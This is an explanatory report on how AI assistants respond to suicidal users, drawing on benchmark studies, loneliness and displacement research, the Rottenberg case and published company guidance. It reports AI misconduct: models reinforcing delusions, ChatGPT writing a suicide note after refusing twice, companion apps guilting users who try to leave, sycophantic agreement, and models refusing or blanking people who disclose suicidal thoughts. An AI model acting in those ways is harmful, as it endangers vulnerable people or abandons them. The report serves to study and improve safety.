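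Recent models did much better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users connect with human support. They also reinforced delusions and mania in only roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Some of the research on users described earlier was done when those older models were current or before, so the rescues and failures it reports may not reflect how current models behave.

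The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. Such a request can be ordinary fiction, a way to express pain the user can't state directly, or preparation for death. Refusing would be wrong for many writers, but because some users may be in danger, an assistant could ask how much of the story is about the user before helping.

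Transluce also addressed a weakness of many other tests, which reach models through the developer interface instead of the apps people use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to compare the two. Apart from their crisis-resource banners, the apps were not generally safer. This makes it less likely that Nepal's results, which came from models without the apps' extra layers, greatly understate how well users are protected. Because Transluce depended on the companies it was judging for this access, it published its transcripts and a template of the agreements it had signed with them.

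*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 200 invented cases, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The cases included suicide risk, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse and no risk at all. Nearly every model did well overall, but the models were weaker at finding out enough about the danger the person was in. They averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring the risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Crisis counsellors spend much of a call exploring the risk, and an assistant that skips this can't tell a passing wish to disappear from a plan to attempt suicide that night.

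Overall scores from different tests can't be compared. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score for clinical judgement and risk exploration in K-Bench, but scored below the median in DistressBench, with 69.4%. This is partly because it sometimes returned blank replies in DistressBench (without them it scored 75.3%) and partly because the two tests reward different things. A developer could truthfully describe the same model as the best available or as below average, depending on which test it cited.

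VERA-MH, an open benchmark launched by the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. Software simulates users who differ in their level of risk and how they reveal it, and an AI judge grades every conversation against the same list of criteria. According to Vowels and colleagues, the version they compared with K-Bench had 90 conversations of 20 turns each, which clinicians had also rated to check the scoring. Using one list makes results easier to compare than DistressBench's separate lists do, but an assistant can't earn credit for a suggestion tailored to one user, such as texting their sister.

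OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It is meant to cover the full range of mental health conversations, including those about a difficult relationship or everyday stress, because most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. This range matters for suicide prevention too. The person in the example might first have written to an assistant about avoiding their sister's calls, weeks before mentioning any wish to stop existing, and a good reply then might have got the sisters talking before there was a crisis. People will use the test to judge some of OpenAI's own models, so it helps that the benchmark is open to others.

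Another group selected 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test of general medical conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on them and found no statistically clear winner among the top models. It also measured how often models refused to answer. Refusal rates matter separately because two models with similar average scores can carry different risks if one sometimes leaves a person with no help at all.

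Tests that last only a few turns may also miss some problems. In DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% when the user sent one message and 68.5% when there were several, though the longer conversations may simply have been harder. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and testers who were paid to provoke failures. The model broke at least one rule in 18 of them, most often by going along with a user in crisis instead of stepping in. Because the testers were seeking failures, the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens to ordinary users, but it does show that good behaviour in the first few replies may not last.

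### Whether any test scores protective factors

In the scoring example, the active-engagement reply got no credit for asking "what is your sister like, when things are good between you?" But a counsellor might ask that question to draw out a reason for living.

Neither DistressBench nor K-Bench gives models a separate score for asking about protective factors or strengthening them. None of DistressBench's seven groups of criteria covers them, although a clinician could have written such a criterion for a particular conversation. K-Bench's invented users differ in their protective factors, and Vowels and colleagues count exploring those factors as part of safe support, but any credit a model gets for this is included in a broader score. Transluce's measure of connecting users with human support comes closer, since close relationships are a protective factor, but it leaves out others, such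 as the user's plans, beliefs and pets.

This gap is partly defensible, because no trial has shown that adding a conversation about reasons for living prevents suicide attempts. But many other benchmark criteria haven't been tested to see whether they prevent deaths or attempts either. Clinicians include them because they reflect good practice.

The gap could still affect what developers build. A company that trains or selects models by their benchmark results gets a better score when a model gives a hotline number, but not when it asks about the person's dog. It wouldn't be difficult to add a criterion for whether the reply picks up on something the person has said they care about, without arguing or making them feel guilty. The counsellor who asked about the birthday cake would pass, and the one who told the caller that their sister would never get over losing them would fail.

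### Withdrawing as the risk grows

An assistant can be kind and give the right number while still discouraging further conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in OLMo-2-32b, an open model with public training data. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients. In each conversation they sent seven messages, each revealing another risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or a stressful event. They wrote the messages in their own words and rated each reply before sending the next message, producing 829 rated replies.

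Researchers checked whether the model named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource, and invited the person to keep talking about the problem. The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support. It gave a specific resource, such as a crisis line, in 41% of its replies and invited the person to keep talking in only 14%.

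Invitations to keep talking also became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm without suicidal intent, Judd and colleagues estimated that an invitation was 16% as likely at the seventh message as at the first. The estimated chance at the seventh message was 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%). Over the same messages, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. It seems to have drifted towards only referring the person elsewhere, encouraging them less to go on talking as the reasons for concern grew.

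Judd and colleagues consider this a hazard because a person who has just revealed something painful may feel judged or abandoned. That is plausible, and users in earlier interviews described feeling rejected by scripted safety messages. But the therapists were acting, so the study didn't measure how anyone felt. It also can't separate the effect of growing risk from the effect of a longer conversation, since every new message increased both. A model that stopped inviting further talk after seven messages on any topic would have produced the same decline.

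OLMo-2-32b, a model from 2025, referred users to outside help without inviting them to talk. Several newer models in Nepal's tests did the opposite, continuing the conversation but leaving out outside help. A combined policy requires both, so a test would need to count both referrals and invitations to talk to catch these failures.

The blank replies in DistressBench are an extreme form of withdrawal. Claude Fable 5 ended as many as 7.5% of its conversations with an empty message, apparently because a filter had blocked the reply. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where a user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning, so the filter seems to have reacted more to agitation than to the danger of suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter came from Anthropic or from the service they used to reach the model, and people using Anthropic's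 own app may never have encountered it.

The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, returned an empty message in only 1.7% of conversations, and its overall score rose because it replied more often. On the conversations that both versions answered, it scored slightly lower than the previous version (72.6% against 74.9%).

### Telling a model what to do

The comparison between the two versions of Fable shows that fewer refusals and better replies are separate goals. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested that distinction in *Risk and Refusal* by giving eight models more than 3,000 social media posts, many from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts.

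Each model answered under four conditions: the post alone, the post with labels describing its content, the post with a protocol written with clinicians, and the post with both. For the Reddit posts, the labels named themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. The protocol set out how to respond at three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model should put immediate safety first, give crisis resources and help connect the person to people they trust. At the lowest, it should respond with empathy and not treat the message as an emergency.

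An AI judge then decided whether the model had refused. A referral counted as a refusal only if it replaced a real response to the person, so the route-only reply from the first section would count but the combined reply would not. A second judge checked for 29 problems, such as ignoring what the person had said, stigmatising them or agreeing with a harmful belief. Goel and colleagues call a reply risky if it has at least one.

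When given only the post, most models almost never refused. Refusals were common in only a few, including Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that refused in 21% to 28% of cases. But 18% to 64% of replies to the Reddit posts were risky, depending on the model, mainly because they were inattentive to what the person had disclosed. Checking only for refusals would have missed this problem in most of the models.

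Labels made the models engage more often but didn't reliably make their replies safer, and sometimes made them riskier. The protocol consistently reduced refusals and risk. Perhaps a label like "burdensomeness" on its own identifies the problem but not how to respond, so the model may offer easy reassurance or agree too readily. The protocol includes instructions to ask about safety and help the person reach someone. Goel and colleagues also found signs that models may refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts through the same internal mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests, which would help explain why some have treated a search for help as a threat.

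The result is encouraging for companies that write instructions about suicide for their assistants, but leading assistants may benefit less because they may already do much of what the protocol requires. Most of the eight models are small, and K-Bench found that instructions to act more like a therapist mainly helped weaker models. People also wrote the posts for other people, not for an assistant. Because the test graded only single replies, it can't show whether a model would still follow the protocol after the user had refused help ten times.

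### What a high score leaves open

All these tests compare replies with what clinicians think a good reply contains, and clinicians don't always agree. Two K-Bench clinicians rating the severity of suicide risk in the same conversation gave the same answer 65.7% of the time. Rein's clinicians agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the distress, partly because some wanted the assistant to name it and others were satisfied if it acted accordingly. The AI judges matched individual clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians matched one another, which makes the scoring consistent but doesn't mean the clinicians' standard is correct.

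A reply that meets more criteria isn't necessarily one that a clinician would send. Rein and colleagues asked their clinicians whether they would send each of 492 replies. Those they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't. The difference is small, and the clinicians barely agreed with one another about which replies to send. A list of criteria can also miss a serious fault that its author didn't foresee, such as a false claim to have alerted someone.

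The simulated users are another limitation. In DistressBench, the user's second and third messages are the same whatever the assistant says, so the user is equally distressed whether the assistant asks about the dog or repeats the hotline number. Software that improvises the user's part, as in VERA-MH, can respond to the assistant, but its replies are a model's prediction of what a suicidal person would say. They can't show whether a real person would call their sister or survive.

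So a reply can earn full credit without helping anyone. An assistant gets points for giving the 988 number whether or not the person calls, and most people who see a crisis number probably don't call it. A reply can also fail a test and still seem to help, as with the Ash user who was grateful for a conversation that the audit had counted as a failure. Perhaps the urge to self-harm would have passed anyway, and perhaps that user will need the missing crisis number next time. A benchmark can't measure what happens to people later, because its users are simulated.

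## Whether support from an assistant weakens or strengthens human ties

A reply that helps someone tonight could still do harm if it leaves them more alone next month. Critics of active engagement worry that an assistant that talks with a person about their relationships every night may replace those relationships. Researchers use the term "displacement" for time or confidences that go to a machine instead of to people. It can happen without any attachment to the machine, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing their mother has lost a conversation with her. Emotional reliance is more serious, because the person's other relationships or duties suffer.

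### Displacement and rehearsal

Suppose the person who has been ignoring their sister's calls tells an assistant about their suicidal thoughts at midnight and feels better. The thoughts return the next night, and because the assistant helped last time, they go back to it. By the end of the week they have told the assistant everything and feel less need to explain it to someone who might cry or panic. When the sister finally gets through, they talk about the dog, and she doesn't come over because she hears nothing alarming.

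The same midnight conversation could also lead the person to contact their sister. They may find it a little easier to say aloud that they wish they could stop existing once they have typed it. The assistant could help them write her a text and practise what to say if she asks whether they are safe, and she might then come round on Sunday.

Rehearsal and displacement both begin with relief, so a user's satisfaction at the end of a chat doesn't show which is happening. Rehearsal does seem to happen, since some of Ajmani's respondents turned to another person after using the chatbot. Displacement is harder to measure because people rarely notice the conversations they didn't have.

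### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, began complaining of anxiety and poor sleep in the autumn of 2024. According to NPR's August 2026 report, she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT.

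Many of Rottenberg's requests to ChatGPT were ordinary, such as asking for recipes, help with her CV and names for a puppy. But she had also used a popular prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry, and she told Harry that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery. ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeing a therapist, writing a safety plan and contacting 988. NPR couldn't establish whether she ever called 988. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

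The journalist Laura Reiley doesn't believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, Chatterjee (2026) reports in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*. But Reiley thinks that if her daughter hadn't used it, there would have been "more spillover into her relationships with real people", and her daughter might be alive. Her daughter's parents and best friend knew she was struggling but not how badly, and her therapist didn't know she was suicidal.

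The case shows that someone can confide in an assistant for months while living with attentive parents and seeing a therapist, without any of them finding out. It also shows the limits of a referral, since ChatGPT advised Rottenberg to talk to a therapist when she already had one and was hiding the worst from that therapist. Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said the right response was to ask why she didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else.

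But nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have told someone if she hadn't had ChatGPT. Reiley and Whiteside both describe deep shame, which might have kept her silent anyway. WKBW reports that she prompted Harry not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private, so she may have chosen secrecy before the chatbot had any influence on her. People also hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians long before chatbots existed. In 2003, Katie Busch and colleagues reported on patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving. Among those whose last answer about suicidal thoughts was on record, 78% had denied having them.

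### An evening's relief

There is good evidence that talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness for a while, which is the first step towards displacement. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after 15 minutes of one of five activities.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
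| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI that people took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Each group had only 32 to 58 people, and the fall in loneliness in the YouTube group could be due to chance. Still, the AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a stranger did.

In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to an AI companion every day for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. But loneliness also declined over the week in a comparison group that only answered the questions, so there is little sign that the benefit built up from day to day. This pattern is compatible with people returning repeatedly for short-lived relief, though many harmless comforts also wear off by the next evening.

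De Freitas and colleagues found that an AI companion designed to be caring lowered loneliness by 8.7 points in a single session, compared with 2.1 points for an assistant that helped with any topic but gave no emotional responses. They attribute most of the difference to users feeling heard. A developer who makes an assistant colder to discourage reliance may therefore also remove much of the comfort it gives.

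### Heavy users and lonely users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial with ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

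On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both results. The heaviest users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users who had started with similar scores.

Fang and colleagues didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so their study can't show that heavy use made people lonely. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it can't account for what happens later. Somebody whose partner leaves in the second week is likely to become lonelier and to talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness.

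The topics were randomly assigned, so they provide better evidence about cause. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Among those who already saw little of other people, personal conversations led to even less socialising. This matters for someone in crisis, who may be isolated and is likely to talk about personal things. But this last finding applies only to a subgroup, and the prompts were closer to "what am I grateful for?" than to thoughts of suicide.

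*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed companion users for longer but has the same problem with cause and effect. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people. But they measured both in the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they had little company. After accounting for earlier well-being and later use, they found no direct link between chatbot use in the first survey and well-being a year later.

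### Changing how the assistant behaves

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by randomising the chatbot's behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it either warm and eager for a relationship or cold and formal. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

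The warm versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who had talked to a warm version scored about 6 points higher both on sadness when conversations ended and on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for warmth, and those released in 2025 came fairly close to that level.

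About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk's team treats as a possible sign of dependency. For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm version, one more showed this pattern than would have if they had discussed politics with a cold version. This is worrying because an assistant designed to talk with suicidal people would offer both warmth and emotional conversation.

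Yet the trial found no sign that warmth damaged people's human ties. After a month, the warm and cold groups scored about the same on loneliness and social connection. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companions, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. In that trial too, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Users who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their dealings with people. This may hint that they were using the companion to practise for human contact, but the evidence is self-reported.

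Flattery from an assistant may harm human ties more than warmth does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed whatever view the user held, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two AIs, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel they had already discussed the problem enough, and expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand.

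This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether people who confide in a machine stop telling anyone else. The differences were small, and the experiment measured expectations, not whether people went on to have the conversation. In a three-week trial by the same team, users of the sycophantic AI were a little less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with others. An assistant can draw out a person's own reasons for living, as a good counsellor does, without flattering the person, so developers can probably avoid some of this harm without ending the conversation.

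### Two weeks without an assistant

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 American users agreed to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the sites and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device.

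The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT, as they normally would have.

The effect is small and uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in, and people willing to give up AI for $40 a week may have expected to feel better. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). Zhao and colleagues found no effect on mood or general well-being, and they didn't study people in crisis. For someone with only the assistant to talk to at three in the morning, losing it might have the opposite effect.

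If the result holds, it weakens one argument for only handing suicidal users to a human. Only about 3% of the conversations in the study concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the displacement seems to have come mainly from everyday help. A company could stop its assistant from discussing suicide without reducing that displacement. Rottenberg, too, used ChatGPT for everyday help, with recipes and her CV, as well as for therapy.

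### Whether a machine can supply belonging

In the interpersonal theory of suicide, people belong when they have company and when they and others care about each other. An assistant can provide something like company, which can make a user feel less lonely for an evening. But it doesn't need looking after, so it can't give the user the kind of reason for living that comes from being responsible for a child, a sister or a dog.

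Experiments suggest that people value care partly for its source. In 2025 Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues published nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants read empathic replies written by AI. Some participants were told that a human had written them. Participants found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written it, and it improved their feelings more. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed care or shared emotion. Replies also seemed less empathic when participants suspected that a human had used AI to help write them.

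A 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found a similar penalty. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages written by untrained humans, but people felt less heard when they learned that AI had written them.

The loss is only partial, since people in De Freitas's experiment who knew they were talking to an AI still felt less lonely afterwards. Those who took it for a person improved by a few more points, but that comparison is weak because they had started out lonelier and the researchers excluded the 63% who saw through the deception. None of these experiments measured whether people felt they belonged anywhere a month later. They support using an assistant for comfort and for help in finding words. They also suggest why a clumsy text from the sister might mean more to the person than a well-written one from an AI.

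### Reasons to keep people talking

A company might also profit from the relationship it is supposed to be discouraging. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model behind general-purpose chatbots is "to keep you engaged as long as possible". The incentive is clearest in companion apps, which sell the relationship itself. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas's team collected 1,200 replies from companions on six platforms after software had chatted with them and said goodbye. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if nobody had said goodbye. Such replies would be especially cruel to someone who already feels like a burden.

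The incentive is less straightforward for a general-purpose assistant. If customers pay a fixed subscription, every extra message costs the company money, whereas a service funded by advertising earns more when people stay. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent. But a company can encourage long conversations without wanting them. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single exchanges, and Kirk's trial shows relationship-seeking models are most appealing at the start. When Ibrahim's team let 500 people try three styles of AI, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they didn't think its advice was more useful.

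That makes it risky to let users choose the style. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that companies will probably have to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves.

### Safeguards against reliance

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that the same share showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, with some overlap between the groups. In difult test conversations about reliance, its updated model followed the company's guidelines 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. These test scores measure ChatGPT's replies and don't track whether users contact a friend.

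In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI, ChatGPT says it is there to add to what people give the user, "not replace them". It also offers to be there at any time, and ends by asking what makes talking to AI easier. The question is useful because the answer may reveal shame or a fear of being judged, but it also gives the user another reason to keep talking to ChatGPT. The effect on the user's human ties therefore depends largely on whether the next reply turns the answer into something the user could say to a person.

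ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. These reminders may help somebody who has lost track of time, but a person alone with suicidal thoughts needs company more than a break.

Whiteside's comments on the Rottenberg log suggest a more specific approach. The assistant could ask what stops the person from telling someone, mention that many suicidal people have found someone they could trust when it had seemed impossible, and help them work out what to say. If it remembers earlier conversations, it could ask the next night whether the sister replied. In Kirk's trial, memory made little difference to most outcomes, though it might seem likely to deepen attachment. If the person had come back ten nights in a row without telling anyone, that would also be worth discussing, as long as the assistant didn't threaten to stop talking to them.

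Nobody has shown that these questions lead suicidal users to confide in people. A company could begin to find out by asking consenting users how many people they have spoken to that week and whether anyone else knows what they have told the assistant. If satisfaction rose while those numbers fell, the company would have evidence, which its present tests can't provide, that the assistant was displacing human contact.

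## Ways to combine support with a handoff

Teachers, clergy and youth workers have long asked suicidal people what stops them from telling a friend, then helped them find the words. They do this as community helpers, also called gatekeepers, usually after a few hours or days of training. They aren't clinicians and don't treat anyone. In March 2026, Kaveladze and colleagues proposed that AI assistants should work in much the same way.

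### The community helper model

The proposal has six principles. An assistant that notices signs of a crisis should ask directly how much danger the person is in and respond in proportion. It should stay supportive before and during a referral, without encouraging over-reliance. It should work with the person to choose next steps they could really take. If the person wants more help, the assistant can offer to write a safety plan with them or practise a call to a crisis line. It should talk openly about suicide. It should also be honest about privacy and acknowledge that trained people are more reliable.

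Besides a hotline, the next step can be a peer-support group, online counselling or help with housing, all of which Kaveladze and colleagues mention. Someone about to be evicted may need a housing adviser as much as a counsellor. A text to the user's sister can also be a proper referral, by the standard of a 1971 description of community helping that Kaveladze and colleagues quote. It describes such helping as "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure", because helpers look first to the people their neighbours already turn to.

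Some people have no one else to talk to, and the proposal would let them keep talking to the assistant. But the assistant should still recommend emergency care when the danger is serious enough, even if the user objects.

Seven of the fourteen authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot assistant, and Microsoft Research supported the paper. Two others work for the training company LivingWorks. Microsoft could gain from the paper's call for legal protection for developers who follow such guidelines, and LivingWorks could gain if its kind of training became the model for AI. The authors disclose these ties, which don't make the argument wrong. But the paper doesn't test an assistant that follows the six principles, so its case rests largely on human helpers' results.

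### What training human helpers achieves

Isaac and colleagues (2009), whose review Kaveladze's team cites, found that training improved helpers' knowledge, skills and attitudes. Holmes and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies with longer follow-ups and found that some of the gains in knowledge and confidence lasted, but they found little evidence that trained helpers stepped in more often.

Evidence that this training prevents suicide attempts is much weaker. Suicides in the US Air Force fell by about a third after a prevention programme began in 1996, but training was only one of its many parts. In the best experiment, Danuta Wasserman and colleagues (2015) randomised 168 schools in ten European countries, with about 11,000 pupils. Some schools trained their staff in a method called Question, Persuade, Refer. A year later, their pupils had not made significantly fewer suicide attempts than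 pupils in the comparison schools. In other schools, which taught the pupils themselves about mental health and coping, about 0.7% reported a first attempt, against 1.5% in the comparison schools.

One possible reason is that the pupils in most danger never came to a teacher. In an American trial of the same training, Peter Wyman and colleagues (2008) found that pupils who had already attempted suicide were less willing than others to seek help from adults at school. An AI assistant has less of this problem, because the person has usually written to it already. Saltz and Leibowicz report that someone they consulted asked whether chatbots should be seen as the equivalent of gatekeepers rather than emergency services.

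So the school trial may understate what a helper can do once a conversation has started. But it doesn't show that the conversation works, and the assistant still has to get people to contact someone, which is the step where most drop out.

### One conversation from start to finish

In the first example, the combined reply asked the person with the sister whether they also think about ending their life. Suppose they answer, "Sometimes. Not tonight."

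The assistant thanks them for saying so and asks whether they have made any kind of plan and whether they have ever tried to kill themselves. The second question matters because most AI systems have no access to that history, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out. The person answers no to both. The assistant can now slow down, though it should ask about suicide again before the chat ends.

The assistant then looks for a reason for living by asking, "You said sometimes. When is it quieter?" The person says Sundays used to be all right, when they walked the dog with their sister. The assistant asks what the dog is like on a walk, rather than saying that the dog needs them, and the person replies with their longest message of the evening.

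Then the person writes, "She's got enough to deal with without me." A good therapist would neither agree with this nor dismiss it. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a clinician who offers to examine the evidence for the feeling with the patient. Here the evidence is a list of missed calls, so the assistant asks, "What do you think she's hoping for when she rings?" The person replies, "That I'll pick up, I suppose."

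Now the assistant can suggest a particular contact. It first asks whether the sister is safe to tell or whether someone else would be easier, since the obvious relative is sometimes the cause of the crisis. The person trusts her but can't face a call, so they settle on a text and write, "Sorry I've been quiet. Can I come on Sunday?" The assistant points out that she won't know from this that anything is wrong, and asks whether the person wants her to know. The person adds, "I've been in a really bad way and I don't want to be on my own with it."

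Talking about the dog first gives the person something to ask for. It is easier for them to write "Can I come on Sunday?" than to write only that they are in trouble.

Sunday may be days away, so the assistant brings up the crisis line again. It tells the person to call or text 988 if the sister doesn't answer or the thoughts get stronger, and offers to practise the first sentence with them. It says that it can't ring anyone or check on them later. Together they write a few lines of a safety plan in the person's phone, beginning with "I stop answering my sister" as a warning sign. The assistant then asks whether the thoughts of suicide have changed since they started talking, and suggests sending the text before closing the chat.

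### When the danger is immediate

If the person had instead said they meant to kill themselves that night, the assistant should wait to talk about the dog, because someone in that state may not be able to take in more than one request at once. The assistant could write, "Please call 988 now, or 911 if you might act before they answer. Can you go to another room, away from anything you could use to hurt yourself?" It should then ask who is nearest, which may be a neighbour rather than the sister.

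An AI assistant should stay in the chat after giving a suicidal user a crisis line number. Crisis counsellors win the cooperation of most callers at imminent risk by talking with them, and an assistant can at least keep the user company while they wait for someone to answer. If the user won't speak aloud, the assistant can suggest texting 988 or asking a neighbour to come over.

The assistant in this example can't send emergency services, as a counsellor could, and it has to say so.

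### When the person refuses all human help

Some people will refuse to contact a crisis line, a relative or anyone else. They might still change their minds, so an assistant that drops the subject after one refusal, as some did in Nepal's test, gives up on them too early. However, repeating the recommendation ten times can feel mechanical.

When a suicidal user refuses a handoff, the assistant would do better to ask why. If the person says, "Last time I told someone, the police came," the assistant can explain honestly how crisis lines decide to send help. If they say their sister would panic, it can ask who else they could tell who wouldn't. If the person still refuses, it can leave the crisis line's number in the chat and continue with the parts of a safety plan that a person can do alone, including making their surroundings safer.

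The assistant would then raise human help again only when it had a new reason to, such as a worsening in the user's mood, an objection it had just answered, or the end of the conversation. No study has tested this timing, but it would be easy to compare with the two extremes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes new OpenAI guidance relevant to these refusals, although its examples are about things like sending an angry email. Under this guidance, the assistant should help people consider what they might want on reflection, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would want as a decision they have already made. For a suicidal user, this seems to allow the assistant to bring up the sister again, but not to message her without permission.

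### When the user is a minor

With a 14-year-old, the assistant should try much sooner and harder to involve an adult. Kaveladze and colleagues wrote their proposal for adults and older adolescents. They say that younger children need stricter safeguards and reasonable limits on their freedom to choose. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* demands that any AI for young people make a warm handoff to a crisis service when it detects acute distress.

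Suppose the person with the sister is 14 and the sister is 16. The assistant can still help write the text, but a 16-year-old shouldn't be the only one who knows. The assistant might also ask, "Which grown-up would be easiest to tell?" If the child is afraid of a parent, the assistant can suggest a school counsellor, an aunt or a children's helpline.

Children often ask for secrecy, and the assistant shouldn't promise it. Since December 2025, OpenAI has told its models to refuse to help users aged 13 to 17 conceal harm (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). When there is a credible risk, the models should encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults, and should make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. The teenager should also know if a parent might receive an alert from a linked account.

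All this assumes the assistant knows the user's age. Users can lie about it, and companies can't reliably check it without asking for more proof of identity. If a user mentions homework and a curfew, the assistant can ask how old they are.

Written principles also don't guarantee good behaviour. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the product extensively and found that it failed in five key areas.

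### What companies tell their assistants to do

OpenAI publishes the most detailed instructions in its *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), a public description of how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* tells an assistant discussing mental health to acknowledge the person's feelings, help them explore what they are experiencing and offer resources. The assistant "should never change or quit the conversation", and it shouldn't diagnose anyone, recommend a specific treatment or give unrealistic reassurance.

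OpenAI gives sample replies to a user who has written that they let everyone down and might kill themselves. It marks three of them as violations. One says that the assistant isn't a therapist and gives a hotline, one changes the subject, and one begins, "There's many great things in life to live for". So OpenAI rejects both a bare referral and a cheerful list of reasons to live.

Its approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests contacting someone the user trusts and lists two crisis services, but contains no questions. A community helper would want to know whether the user meant to act tonight and who that trusted person might be. An assistant could ask in its next message, but a user who isn't asked anything may not reply.

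OpenAI also ranks its instructions, and the ranking affects how much support users can count on. Nobody outside the company can override a "root" rule, and one of these forbids any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ties. The guidance on mental health conversations, including the line about never quitting, is only a "user" default, which businesses can override, so a company that builds a homework app on OpenAI's models could tell them to give a crisis number and stop.

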